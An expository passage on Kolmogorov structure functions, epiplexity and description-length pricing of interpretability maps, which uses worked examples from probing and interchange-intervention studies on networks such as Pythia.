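### Why a short code also gives a good fit

A model fits x well if x is a typical member of the set. The *randomness deficiency* measures how atypical it is:

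δ(x|S) = log₂|S| − K(x|S),

where K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it has the list S as input. Among all strings of 1,000 symbols, the string in the table has a deficiency of about 1,000 − 474 = 526 bits, because very few strings have so few ones. Among the strings with exactly 100 ones its deficiency is about zero, since no simple property distinguishes it from the others.

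A model can fit well and still be more complex than it needs to be. Vereshchagin and Shen give the example of an n-bit string x that looks like coin tosses, with the set of all n-bit strings as its model. Removing another random string y from the set leaves x typical of what remains, but describing the new set takes about n extra bits, because the description has to specify y.

The main theorem of Vereshchagin and Vitányi connects fit with code length. Up to logarithmic terms, the lowest deficiency that any model within the budget can achieve is

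h_x(α) + α − K(x),

which is the height of the curve above the sufficiency line. With no budget, the string in the table has a lowest deficiency of 1,000 + 0 − 474 = 526 bits, as before. It follows that the model with the shortest two-part code within a budget also fits the data about as well as any model within that budget.

The example with y suggests why. Almost any other string would have worked as well as y, so x has an enormous number of equally wasteful models. Vereshchagin and Shen show that if a string has 2^k models of the same size and complexity, it also has a model of that size that is about k bits simpler. They find it by listing the models one after another and keeping only the strings that occur in many of them. These strings are relatively few and appear in a small number of batches, so a short description can specify the batch that contains x.

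This theorem holds for each individual string, whereas results in classical statistics usually hold only with high probability over random data. It also doesn't assume that one of the candidate models is true. This is convenient for interpretability because a small causal graph is unlikely to describe everything a network does.

The theorem requires that the second part of the code use only the model's own predictions. Vereshchagin and Vitányi illustrate this with data that consist of n zeros. One hypothesis is that a fair coin produced them, and the other is that the source always produces zeros. If the sender may compress the data in any way after stating the hypothesis, she can send "print n zeros" in either case, and the two hypotheses are equally good. If she must use each hypothesis's own code, the data take n bits under the fair coin and none under the source of zeros. For the same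 reason, a researcher who corrects the errors of an interpretation should count the bits that the corrections take in a code based on the interpretation's own predictions.

No program can compute the structure function to any reasonable precision, but a program can approximate it from above by running all possible programs in parallel and keeping the shortest two-part code found so far. Nobody can tell when it has found the shortest one overall. Randomness deficiency is harder to approximate, because no program can do so steadily from above or from below. Minimising the two-part code is therefore an indirect way to find a well-fitting model when one can't measure the fit. It doesn't locate the corner of the curve, though, because no program can find a minimal sufficient statistic in general, even when given both x and K(x).

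### The curve for an interpretive map

We can draw a similar curve for an interpretive map by plotting the bits needed to describe the map on the horizontal axis and the bits needed to correct its errors on the vertical axis. The receiver of the correction bits already has the network and the inputs. These bits correct a probe's predicted labels or, for an alignment map, the network's outputs after interchange interventions wherever they differ from the algorithm's. Sutter and colleagues' results for reversible networks of increasing depth are a rough version of this curve, with depth in place of map bits and IIA in place of correction bits.

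For the four-input network's lookup table, the curve is a straight line from twelve correction bits to twelve map bits, with no corner. Sending the table's twelve free entries as corrections takes twelve bits, and moving an entry into the map removes one correction bit and adds one map bit. If a network actually carries a variable along some direction of its activations, a short description of that direction corrects many swaps at once. The curve then drops steeply before it flattens, and the corner is a candidate stopping point.

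At a true corner, the remaining disagreements should look like noise. If they all involve the same shape or the same name, a short addition to the map would presumably remove them, and a better corner lies further right. A curve with several corners would give several candidate maps, just as a string can have several partial models.

Some of the theory carries over directly. The map and the corrections together describe the algorithm's outputs, so their total length can't be less than the shortest description of those outputs for someone who has the network. Any map that a researcher trains also gives an upper bound on the curve, because a better map of the same length may exist. A corner she finds therefore shows that a map of that length can fit that well, but she may miss a corner because her maps were poorly trained.

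The theorem about fit also carries over, but in a form that isn't much help with alignment maps. It concerns models of a string, which here is the list of the algorithm's outputs on all the swaps. The receiver already has the list of swaps, so the algorithm is enough to give a short description of the string without involving the network. If any program may serve as a model, the curve reaches zero once the budget is large enough for the algorithm, whatever the network is, so the theorem only guarantees a good model of the algorithm, which the researcher already has.

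An interpretation is a claim about how the network relates to the algorithm, so every candidate model has to use the network. Using the network isn't enough, because a map can decode the input from the activations and then run the algorithm itself. A corner in the structure function is therefore clear evidence about the network only if it occurs at a budget too small for the map to contain the algorithm. This is the requirement that Cotler and Rezchikov's inequality places on decoders, expressed in bits. The problem affects probes less when people have assigned the labels by hand, since there may be no short program that produces parts of speech.

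Researchers also restrict their maps to a class, such as rotations, whereas Kolmogorov allowed any finite set as a model. Vereshchagin and Shen describe which results still hold for restricted families of models. They require that a program can list the family, that the family includes the set of all n-bit strings, and that smaller sets from the family can cover any larger one without too much overlap. Under these conditions, short codes still correspond to good fits. Almost every shape of curve still occurs, but with an error of order √(n log n) instead of log n.

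*Hamming balls* are one family that meets the conditions. Each ball contains every string that differs from some central string in at most r places. Such balls would be natural models for a message sent over a line that flips a few bits. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that a string can be a typical member of a very simple set and yet have no good model among the Hamming balls. Similarly, if the curve for rotations has no corner, a simple non-linear map may still exist. For example, a search among linear maps could miss the scheme used by the recurrent networks that stored a symbol's position as the magnitude of a vector.

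The covering condition lets a sender exchange one bit of position for one bit of model. Rotations have no obvious equivalent, because a rotation that corrects one swap may spoil others. In the four-input network, no rotation makes all sixteen swaps agree, so the curve for rotations levels off above zero no matter how precisely the angle is specified. A slope of −1 therefore indicates memorising only if the class of maps is flexible enough to memorise.

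Vereshchagin and Vitányi express a similar reservation about ordinary statistics. A class such as coins with a fixed bias is much less expressive than the class of all short programs, but it includes biases that no program can compute. They describe their results as "pristine truths that hold in a platonic world" and offer them as a guide for more practical theories.

### When the best model is about halting programs

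A model can be optimal in all these respects and still reveal nothing recognisable about the data. Vereshchagin and Shen show this with a construction that works for every string.

1. Choose a number m. Run all programs of at most m bits in parallel, and list each string when a program first prints it and halts.
2. Count the strings in the finished list, and write the count as a sum of powers of 2. For example, 13 = 8 + 4 + 1.
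3. Cut the list into consecutive blocks of these sizes, and take the block that contains x as the model.

A block of 2^j strings takes about m − j bits to describe, and the position of x within it takes j bits, so the total is about m bits. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that for any model of x, some choice of m gives a block that is no more complex than that model and has a two-part code at least as short, up to logarithmic terms. But the leading digits of the count are enough to specify a block, and these digits carry information about which programs halt and have no particular connection with x.

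Where the curve drops steeply, all the models at the bottom of the drop contain essentially the same information as the block. Vereshchagin and Shen consider an old sound recording with dust and scratches. Two different recordings could have the same minimal sufficient statistic, and it would be a fact about computation. They write that this "looks like a failure", since one might hope that the statistic would be the original music, with the scratches left over as noise.

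Strings for which this matters are extremely rare. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that if a randomised program produces an n-bit string, the probability that the string has no well-fitting model of up to α bits is at most about 2^(−α) times a polynomial in n. Leonid Levin, who discussed the structure function with Kolmogorov, told Vereshchagin and Vitányi that he never published on it because he didn't believe strings with much information about which programs halt could exist in the world.

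Vereshchagin and Shen discuss a repair that accepts only *strong models*. A model is strong if a short program computes it from x and halts on every input. Nearly equivalently, some simple rule sorts strings into non-overlapping classes, and the model is the class that contains x. The set of strings with exactly 100 ones is strong, because counting the ones in a string always finishes. Finding a string's block in the list may not finish, because a string that no short program prints will never appear.

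The requirement separates some natural models from the blocks. Some strings have a good strong model even though no block of about the same size and complexity is strong for them. Strong minimal sufficient statistics are also nearly unique, in the sense that a short program that always halts can compute one from any other sufficient statistic.

But some strings have good models and no good strong ones. Vereshchagin and Shen call these strings *strange*, and give the example of an n-bit string with complexity 2n/3. It has a sufficient statistic that takes n/3 bits to describe and leaves n/3 bits for the string's position in the model. Every strong model of this string needs about n/3 more bits for at least one of these two parts, even if the program that computes the model is allowed to be up to n/3 bits long.

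Rotations and reversible networks already meet the requirement in spirit, because they return a value for every activation vector after a fixed number of steps. A researcher who trains one will not discover facts about halting. The construction matters more generally because it shows that the shortest code need not belong to a model people would recognise as an explanation. A researcher who wants a recognisable interpretation has to require that separately.

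### Penalties and Pareto frontiers

To draw a curve in practice, one has to replace K with a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate. *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions* (2025) does this and relates two ways of searching for models. One is to fix a budget and minimise the error within it. The other is to minimise

error + λ × complexity,

where the penalty λ is the number of error bits that one model bit must save to be worth including. The ordinary two-part code has λ = 1. In the example with 100 ones, this makes the last three models in the table tie at 474.4 bits. With any λ between 1 and about 12, the best of the five models is the set of strings with exactly 100 ones, which is the corner of the curve. A higher λ favours the set with at most 128 ones. Trying a range of penalties is thus one way to look for a corner, since a model at a sharp corner remains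 the best over a wide range. (This search misses any partial model that lies above a straight line between two others.)

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, draw such curves for probes. A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto-optimal probes form a frontier. To compare two representations, the researchers calculate the *Pareto hypervolume*, the area under the frontier up to some maximum complexity. They recommend publishing the whole curve along with this number, because different curves can have the same area.

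They argue that accuracy and simplicity each give absurd results when used alone. By the data-processing argument, the most accurate possible probe measures how much information the sentence contains about its own grammar. If only the simplest probes count, the best representation is usually a *one-hot encoding*, which merely identifies each word. A very simple probe can't use much more than a word's identity, which is already the most important clue to its part of speech. With such probes, even a random vector for each word does better than BERT in almost every case.

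For linear probes, Pimentel and colleagues measure complexity by the rank of the probe's weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the probe reads from the activations, or by its *nuclear norm*, the sum of its singular values. The nuclear norm is easier to use as a penalty because it changes smoothly enough for optimisation. They point out that such a penalty corresponds to a prior over probes, and that someone could choose the prior to favour whichever probes they liked.

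Their other measures of complexity don't require a prior. They shuffle the labels, train the probe on them, and use its training accuracy as its complexity. A probe that fits shuffled labels well can memorise a lot. In a second version, they also shuffle the words, so that the probe can't use sentence structure to memorise. These tests differ from Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, in which a word keeps the same random tag wherever it occurs.

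Even with the full frontier, fastText vectors again seemed to contain more grammatical information than BERT's activations on two tasks: tagging parts of speech and labelling the grammatical relation between two given words. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these strange results to the tasks being too easy. When they asked the probes to parse whole sentences, which means finding all the grammatical relations at once, representations that use context did far better than those that don't. A better way of trading complexity for accuracy had not been enough by itself to produce this clearer result.

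Their frontier also lacks a sufficiency line. The structure function measures both complexity and fit in bits, so a slope of −1 has a meaning, and the curve shows where extra complexity stops reducing the total description length. Accuracy and nuclear norm have no common unit, so a frontier between them can't identify the probe that captures all the regularity and none of the noise, though it can still show that one representation is better than another at every level of complexity.

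### What an observer with limited time can learn

The theorem that makes halting information rare also implies that if a short program and some coin tosses produced the data, a short model almost certainly fits them well, because the model can include the program. Nearly everything a computer generates therefore has very low sophistication. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules and its own practice games. The rules and the training algorithm are both short, so the resulting network contains hardly any information as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. Yet the network is large, and anyone who had to play without repeating the training would need what it has learned.

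Finzi and colleagues therefore limit the observer's running time. They choose the model with the shortest two-part code among all those that run within the limit. The length of this model, L(M), is the *epiplexity* of the data, short for "epistemic complexity". The length of the rest of the code, L(D|M), is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures the information that looks random to this observer. Epiplexity is thus the counterpart of sophistication for an observer with limited time. A configuration file full of randomly generated passwords has high time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity. An algorithm's source code has more epiplexity, because a model has to learn how distant parts of the program depend on one another.

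A simple way to estimate epiplexity is to train a neural network on the data and measure the area under its loss curve above the final loss. This is essentially the same subtraction as in the excess description length. In the invented example with 1,000 labels, the labels that followed a rule took 400 bits, and would have taken 200 at the final rate, so the estimate is 200 bits of epiplexity and 200 bits of time-bounded entropy. For the mostly arbitrary labels, the estimate is about 144 bits of epiplexity and 600 of entropy. Finzi and colleagues also use a more rigorous method, which adds up the divergence between a teacher model and a student model during training.

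A deterministic computation can't add much to the Kolmogorov complexity of its input, but it can create epiplexity for an observer with limited computing time. In Conway's Game of Life, a few fixed rules determine how a grid of cells changes, and stable patterns emerge that move and collide in predictable ways. An observer with unlimited time can just run the rules, but one with less time does better to learn the patterns, and so may need a model longer than the program that generated the data.

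The order of the data also matters to such an observer. Language models learn English text better from left to right than in reverse, although the total information is the same. Finzi and colleagues found that some orderings gave a worse training loss but more epiplexity, and better performance on tasks unlike the training data. Their estimates also help explain why training on text transfers more broadly to other tasks than training on images. They caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, and that this structure may not be useful for a particular task.

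Finzi and colleagues developed the measure for choosing training data, but a time limit would also exclude short, slow interpretive maps that find the input by trying possibilities one by one. It would be less effective against a map that decodes the input directly and then runs the hypothesised algorithm. Comparing two pairs of shapes takes very little time, so a limit strict enough to exclude such a map would probably exclude many legitimate ones too.

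## How would an alignment map be priced under interventions?

A two-part code for a probe encodes the probe and the errors in its predicted labels. A claim tested with interchange interventions has more parts to encode, because it also specifies an algorithm and where each of the algorithm's variables is located in the network. No standard formula exists for the total description length, but we can build one from the codes researchers already use for probes.

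### Four kinds of bits

Suppose Alice has an algorithm, and Bob has the network and a list of interventions. Each item on the list gives a base input, a source input and the variable to swap. Alice wants to tell Bob the algorithm's output for every item, with the network's help. She tells him which coordinates stand for the variable and he makes the swaps. The probabilities that the network then gives to the possible outputs serve as the code for the correct ones. The price of the interpretation is

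L(algorithm) + L(sites) + L(map) + L(outcomes | network, sites, map).

The number of bits for the algorithm depends on the language Alice writes it in. For a task with four objects, suppose the language allows two intermediate variables, each recording whether a pair of objects is equal. There are six pairs, so naming one takes 2.6 bits. The output can be any of the 16 Boolean functions of the two variables, so specifying it takes 4 bits. The usual algorithm for hierarchical equality then takes about 9 bits, though the figure would differ in a language that let Alice describe a repeated part once.

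A *site* is a place where the map applies, such as one layer of a language model at one word of the input. A model with 24 layers has 480 sites for a 20-word sentence, so Alice needs 8.9 bits to name one. If each layer has 1,024 neurons, she needs another 10 bits to say how many coordinates the variable gets.

The outcomes usually take far more. If the code uses only the share of swaps on which network and algorithm disagree, e, each binary outcome takes

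H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. At an IIA of 95%, this is 0.29 bits, so 10,000 outcomes take 2,864 bits.

As a literal message, the total would be wasteful, because Bob could run the algorithm himself once he has it. The first term is included only to penalise complicated hypotheses. An algorithm with no intermediate variables would always have the lowest total, because it has no swaps to get wrong, so it is better to compare savings, meaning the bits that the outcomes would take without the network minus the total. An algorithm without variables then saves nothing. The researcher has to fix the number of interventions beforehand, because every extra one is a chance to save another bit.

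Most published methods contain only some of these terms. Distributed alignment search minimises only the outcome bits. Sutter and colleagues varied the depth of their reversible networks but had no way to convert depth into bits. The independent researcher Ali Uyar includes all four terms in *What Survives Control Calibration?* (2026).

In philosophy, Millhouse's *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019) treats an interpretation as a pair of functions, one from the states of a physical system to the states of an abstract machine, and one from the machine's inputs to interventions on the system. Whatever would be true of the machine under other inputs must correspond to something that would be true of the system under the corresponding interventions. Millhouse ranks rival interpretations by their Kolmogorov complexity, preferring simpler ones. This criterion measures only the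 map and needs no outcome bits, because an interpretation must get the counterfactuals right to qualify.

In a companion article, *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018), Millhouse explains that implementation comes in degrees on this view, and that the length of an interpretation counts relative to the complexity of the machine. A more complex machine can therefore have a longer map, whereas the four-term total only penalises a more complex algorithm. The rules differ because Millhouse's measures how well a system implements a given machine, while the total is used to rank different algorithms as explanations of one network. Millhouse's rule is close to Cotler and Rezchikov's condition on decoders, since a map much simpler than the machine can't contain the machine.

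The same article answers an objection from Joslin, who pointed out that ordinary computers seem to need complicated maps. With virtual memory, the operating system moves a program's data around, so a variable's physical location keeps changing. Millhouse thinks Joslin overstates the complexity. The computer keeps a table of these locations, so a short rule for reading the table can replace a list of them. A language model may also move a variable from one word to another as it processes a sentence, and a map that follows the variable would incur only a small penalty if a short rule described the movement.

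### The price of a rotation

Suppose we make 10,000 interventions on a layer with 1,024 neurons, the width of the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and each intervention has two equally likely outcomes. Encoding the outcomes without the network takes 10,000 bits, so a map can save at most that many.

A common rule assigns ½ log₂ n bits to each of a model's parameters, where n is the number of data points. Typically, n data points determine a parameter to within about 1/√n, so any further digits would be wasted. Stating a number between 0 and 1 to that precision takes log₂ √n bits, which equals ½ log₂ n. For 200 tosses of a coin, the rule gives 3.8 bits, a little less than the 4.4 bits needed to state a frequency in steps of 5%. For 10,000 interventions, it gives 6.64 bits per parameter.

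A rotation of the layer has 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 angles, but many of them have no effect on any swap, as in the 16-neuron network. For a single variable with k coordinates, k × (1,024 − k) numbers are enough.

| Map | Free numbers | Price in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 1,023 | 6,797 |
| Eight coordinates | 8,128 | 54,002 |
| Half of the coordinates | 262,144 | 1.74 million |
| Full rotation, all angles | 523,776 | 3.48 million |

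Only the single direction can save more bits than it takes to describe, and only if its IIA is above 94%. At 90%, describing the errors takes 4,690 bits, which brings the total to 11,487, so Alice would do better to send the outcomes without the network. Even with a perfect IIA, a full rotation would need about 5.9 million interventions to break even.

These penalties would exclude results that look sound. In experiments on Pythia, Sutter and colleagues assigned half of the layer's coordinates to the variable and trained each map on a million interventions. At ½ log₂ n bits per number, a linear map for the 410M model would take 2.6 million bits to describe and could save at most 1 million. Yet in the fully trained model, this map reached near-perfect IIA on new sentences, which it could not have done by memorising the outcomes.

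The rule fails here because it assumes far more data than parameters. Ten thousand binary outcomes contain at most 10,000 bits, or 0.02 bits for each angle of the full rotation, so they can't determine half a million angles to two decimal places. Many combinations of angles would work equally well, and a code doesn't need to include digits that make no difference. A variational code would use almost no bits for an angle that the training data hardly constrain.

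In small networks, the same rule causes the opposite problem. The penalty for a map grows with the logarithm of n, but the number of bits the map can save grows in proportion to n, and researchers can generate as many interventions as they like. For example, the network that Sutter and colleagues trained to hold the variables of the And-Or algorithm has 24 neurons per layer, so if each of the two variables gets twelve coordinates, 144 numbers specify the rotation. They used 1,280,000 interventions to train each map, which makes the penalty 10.14 bits per number. The table assumes that the scores on test data hold for all of these interventions, that the outcomes are balanced, and that the reversible network has 10,000 parameters, an invented figure.

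| Algorithm and map | IIA | Map bits | Outcome bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or, rotation | 1.00 | 1,461 | 0 | 1,461 |
| And-Or-And, rotation | 0.65 | 1,461 | 1,195,600 | 1,197,061 |
| And-Or-And, reversible network | 1.00 | 101,439 | 0 | 101,439 |

The correct interpretation has by far the shortest code, although IIA alone can't separate the first row from the last. But all three totals are below the 1,280,000 bits needed to encode the outcomes without the network. A researcher who had thought only of And-Or-And would find that it shortens the code by more than 90%, and might well accept it. In this regime, code length is useful for comparing interpretations, but a shorter code than the one without the network is weak evidence for any of them.

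### Learning the map block by block

A prequential code avoids having to choose how many bits each parameter takes. It works as it does for probes, except that Alice and Bob retrain a map after each block of interventions. Bob uses the map to make the swaps in the next block, and Alice encodes the outcomes with the probabilities that the network then gives. Alice never sends the map, so a map with half a million angles can still have a short code if training finds good values for them from few interventions.

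Suppose a full rotation learns nothing useful until it has been trained on the first 1,000 of 10,000 interventions, and then predicts 95% of the remaining outcomes correctly. The message takes 1,000 + 9,000 × 0.2864 ≈ 3,578 bits, compared with about 3.5 million when bits are counted per parameter. If the rotation had only memorised the first 1,000 outcomes, as the reversible network apparently did with the algorithm that copies x1, the other 9,000 would take at least one bit each.

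How quickly a map learns may also help distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. Sutter and colleagues report that some of their maps for Pythia had a low IIA for a long time and then improved suddenly. For the untrained 31M model, the loss stayed on a plateau until after 6,000 training steps. With 256 interventions per step, that is about 1.5 million interventions, or halfway through the second pass over the data. If Alice and Bob had updated one map continually and gone through the data once, they would have sent most of the million outcomes before the map was any good. The final IIA was perfect, so it doesn't reflect this slow learning. However, retraining several times on each block might shorten the code. Sutter and colleagues also don't compare how fast maps learn on trained and untrained models.

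### Subtracting what the map can do alone

A powerful map that learns quickly will have a short prequential code even if it does most of the computation itself. To measure its own contribution, we can run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network, with the same algorithm, sites, class of maps and interventions, and take the difference:

bits saved by training = L(outcomes | untrained network) − L(outcomes | trained network).

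Both lengths are prequential, so they include the bits needed to learn the map. The bits for the algorithm and the sites are the same for both networks and cancel out. The table illustrates this with invented figures for 10,000 outcomes.

| Class of maps | Untrained network | Trained network | Saved by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 9,900 | 4,000 | 5,900 |
| Reversible network | 3,000 | 2,500 | 500 |

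On the trained network, the reversible network gives a shorter code than the single direction, but it shortens the code almost as much on the untrained network. The single direction barely shortens the code on the untrained network, so the reduction it gives on the trained one depends on something learned in training.

For the network with two binary inputs, we can calculate exactly how many bits the lookup table takes. On the trained network it takes 12, because the four swaps of an input with itself already give the right answer. The same table works equally well on an untrained network that keeps the four inputs apart and has hidden states for both answers, except that the network's ordinary answers may be wrong, and Alice needs up to 4 more bits to correct them. Training therefore saves at most 4 bits of 16, and that saving reflects only the fact that the network solves the task.

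The honest interpretation of this network, in which h1 carries p, does much better. Naming one of two neurons takes 1 bit, and the interpretation then predicts the outcomes of all sixteen swaps correctly. In an untrained network where swapping h1 has no consistent effect on the output, Alice would need about 16 bits to send the outcomes, nearly all of which training saves.

The choice of interventions can change the difference in code length between the untrained and trained models. With familiar names, non-linear maps for indirect object identification fitted the 410M Pythia model almost perfectly both before and after its training, so the difference would come only from how fast the maps learned. If every new block of interventions used new names, the test with separate names suggests that maps for the untrained model would start each block with no useful predictions, at about 1 bit per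 outcome. A non-linear map for the trained model would need almost no bits once it had found the pattern, so training would save most of the code length. The same non-linear map can therefore look worthless or informative depending on whether the names repeat, so researchers should choose interventions that require the map to generalise. The paper reports only IIA, and nobody appears to have computed these code lengths.

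The difference could even be negative for the 31M and 70M Pythia models, because non-linear maps fitted them less well after training than before. That would be reasonable, since neither model learned the task.

But the subtraction doesn't identify the right algorithm. Sutter and colleagues found that non-linear maps often scored above 0.8 on untrained networks for the task with six objects. At 0.8, each outcome takes 0.72 bits to encode. In the network trained to run And-Or, the non-linear maps for both algorithms were perfect, so the outcomes take almost no bits. Training could therefore save up to 0.72 bits per outcome for the wrong algorithm as well as for the right one. Both algorithms use the same three equalities, and training presumably makes these easier to extract. Choosing between the algorithms would require returning to the total description lengths.

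### Arbitrary answers as a control

Another way to measure what a map does alone is to keep the trained network and change the answers. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to interventions. Its 29 tasks use pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. In one pair, "The author near the senators" should be followed by "is", and "The authors near the senators" by "are". The researchers swap the activations along a single direction at one word and check whether the model's prediction changes to match the other sentence.

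They score a swap by its *log odds-ratio*, which measures how far the swap shifts the odds from the base sentence's next word towards the source sentence's. In terms of code length, the score is how much the code for the source's word shortens plus how much the code for the base's word lengthens. A score of zero means the swap had no effect. For each method, they take the largest effect at any word position in each layer and average these over the layers.

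In the control tasks, the two sentences keep their grammatical classes but get arbitrary next words. In a task about gender, for example, "he" becomes "dog" and "she" becomes "give". Selectivity is again the real score minus the control score. The table gives the averages for the largest model tested, Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters. The *difference in means* is the average activation vector for one class minus the average for the other.

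| How the direction was found | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |

(Selectivity can exceed the effect, presumably because a swap can move the odds the wrong way on the control task.)

Distributed alignment search had by far the largest effect, but it did nearly as well on the arbitrary words and was the least selective of the three methods. The linear probe was more selective in every model with at least 160 million parameters. Arora and colleagues attribute much of alignment search's advantage to being trained with access to the model's outputs, which the other two methods lack. In the 1B model, alignment search also found an effect at every stage of the model's training, including before it began.

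These maps are single directions, so restricting the maps to a very small class did not remove the problem. A direction can apparently combine the part of the activations that carries gender with a part that influences whether the model outputs "dog". Parasite features are a related case. Sutter and colleagues show in their paper of that name that a linear map can connect directions that are causally unrelated in the model's normal operation.

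The price per parameter would have rejected every one of these directions for the 6.9B model. A direction in the model's 4,096-dimensional layers has 4,095 free numbers, and the researchers trained on 400 pairs of sentences, so the price is about 17,700 bits. The direction can save at most 400 bits if Bob knows the two possible words. Yet the swaps worked on 100 new pairs, which is another sign that this price is far too high when data are scarce.

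This control is narrower than Hewitt and Liang's, which gave every word its own random tag. Here all the masculine sentences still share one answer and all the feminine sentences share another, so the control measures how easily a map can connect existing information to a new output. It would not detect a map that memorises individual inputs. The untrained network and the arbitrary answers are complementary baselines, and a careful study would probably use both.

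### Maps that leave nothing to learn

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) avoids the description-length penalty on a learned map by shrinking the network instead of learning a map. The method removes some neurons from a layer, replaces each with a constant or a linear function of the remaining neurons, and adjusts the next layer's weights to compensate. The smaller network serves as the algorithm. Its variables are the remaining neurons, and the map selects those neurons and ignores the others. An intervention on a variable is the same intervention on the same neuron in the original network. Asiaee presents this as a way to avoid the problem with expressive maps, since there is no alignment to train.

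Only the choice of neurons is left to specify. Keeping 128 of 256 takes about 252 bits to specify if any selection is possible. If Alice and Bob use a fixed rule that ranks the neurons, Bob can work out the selection himself. The paper's main rule multiplies the variance of a neuron's activation by the squared size of its outgoing weights. This estimates how much the outputs would change if a constant replaced the activation.

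Asiaee tested the method on image classifiers by swapping the remaining neurons' activations between images and comparing the original and reduced networks' predictions. The table shows the results for a small classifier with ten classes and 256 neurons in the tested layer. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' probabilities, converted to bits (assuming that the paper uses natural logarithms). This is the average number of extra bits per swap if Bob codes the original network's answers with the reduced network's probabilities.

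| Neurons kept | IIA | IIA, random choice of neurons | Extra bits per swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.858 | 0.723 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.538 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 0.483 | 0.378 | 1.49 |

These scores are well below the near-perfect ones that learned maps reach, but this map was fixed and could not be adjusted to raise them. Fixing the map shifts description length from the map to the outcomes, where it is visible. Asiaee also proves a lower bound on IIA. If the original network's top answer always leads by at least γ after a swap, and the mean squared change in the outputs is D, then IIA is at least 1 − 4D/γ². For γ = 2 and D = 0.1, IIA is at least 0.9.

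The paper includes a test that would be useful for any method of penalising complex maps. In many networks, one can multiply a neuron's activation by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing what the network computes. A good rule should select the same neurons before and after this rescaling. Ranking neurons by variance alone fails the test. After strong rescaling of the small classifier, its two selections overlapped no more than random ones would, while the paper's main rule selected exactly the same neurons. Encoding every coefficient of a map to a fixed number of decimal places would have a similar defect, because rescaling the neurons changes how precise the coefficients need to be.

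The drawback is that the "algorithm" is another neural network, with 128 unnamed variables. To find out whether one of them records that x1 = x2, a researcher still needs an interpretive map from the reduced network to the variable "x1 = x2". Asiaee writes only that the variables may support interpretation.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) considers all the implementations that would count as running a given algorithm under some permitted map, and defines *interpretive compression* as the largest distance between any two of them. This distance is smallest when there is one permitted map and the interpretation is the circuit itself, and largest when every map is permitted and the interpretation doesn't constrain the intermediate steps. A large value indicates that the interpretation excludes very little. But interpretive compression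 is a distance between activations, not a number of bits, so one can't add it to the outcome bits and look for the best total.

### A rule that rejected the right answer

Uyar counted the bits needed to describe every part of an interpretation, compared candidates with matched controls, and fixed the whole rule before the final runs. The candidates in each setting came from 120 combinations of algorithm, number of sites and type of map. The bits for a map followed a formula like ½ log₂ n per parameter, and the outcome bits were measured on interventions held out of training. The controls repeated the search at random sites, with shuffled pairs of inputs, or on an untrained model. The rule accepted a candidate only if its total code was within 0.01 bits per example of the shortest, it needed fewer outcome bits than roughly the best 5% of controls of the same complexity, and it kept that lead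 on a different kind of input without refitting. Uyar applied the rule to an artificial system with a known algorithm planted in it, a two-layer transformer trained on indirect object identification, and GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the same task. The rule accepted no candidates in any of the three, and even the planted algorithm, with the correct sites, only tied with the controls.

Any usable rule should accept an interpretation that is correct by construction, so this result counts against the rule. The rule required a candidate to strictly outperform its controls, so the correct interpretation can't pass if enough controls fit the outcomes equally well. The way the conditions combined also caused a problem. In each setting, only one candidate was within 0.01 bits of the shortest code, and there were too few controls of the same complexity to compare it with. The rule therefore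 excluded that candidate and would have accepted nothing, whatever the other comparisons showed. The evidence from the two transformers is somewhat stronger, because the closest candidates with enough controls did worse than those controls. But the two data sets had only 240 and 72 examples, and 28 of the 120 combinations could not be evaluated on GPT-2. Uyar recommends reporting cases with too few suitable controls separately from cases where a candidate loses to its controls, and testing directly whether a rule can recover a planted algorithm.

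## How far does the price depend on the code chosen?

The bit counts for maps in the previous section depend on the code chosen for them, such as one that uses ½ log₂ n bits per parameter. The network's own probabilities determine how many bits the outcomes take. So if two researchers test the same map on the same interventions and get different totals, they must be using different codebooks for algorithms, sites or maps.

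### A constant that can decide the result

Anyone who measures simplicity by the shortest description has to say in which language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents Kolmogorov's use of a universal machine as an answer to this problem, and the answer rests on the *invariance theorem*. For any two suitable universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that every object x satisfies

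|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The constant depends on the machines but not on x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, for which the constant is roughly the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other.

Changing the machine can lengthen one map's description by c bits and shorten another's by c bits, so the theorem guarantees their ranking only if the description lengths differ by more than 2c bits. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's guess that "reasonable" machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. If c is 300, the ranking might reverse for any gap of up to 600 bits. The algorithm for hierarchical equality took about 9 bits, so comparisons between small algorithms fall well within this margin. The gap between the right and wrong interpretations of the And-Or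 network is 100,000 bits, which is far outside it.

The theorem also covers unreasonable machines. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that any given sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. Conversely, *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a universal machine built to print strings of zeros so rarely that, on that machine, they are more complex than any other string of the same length.

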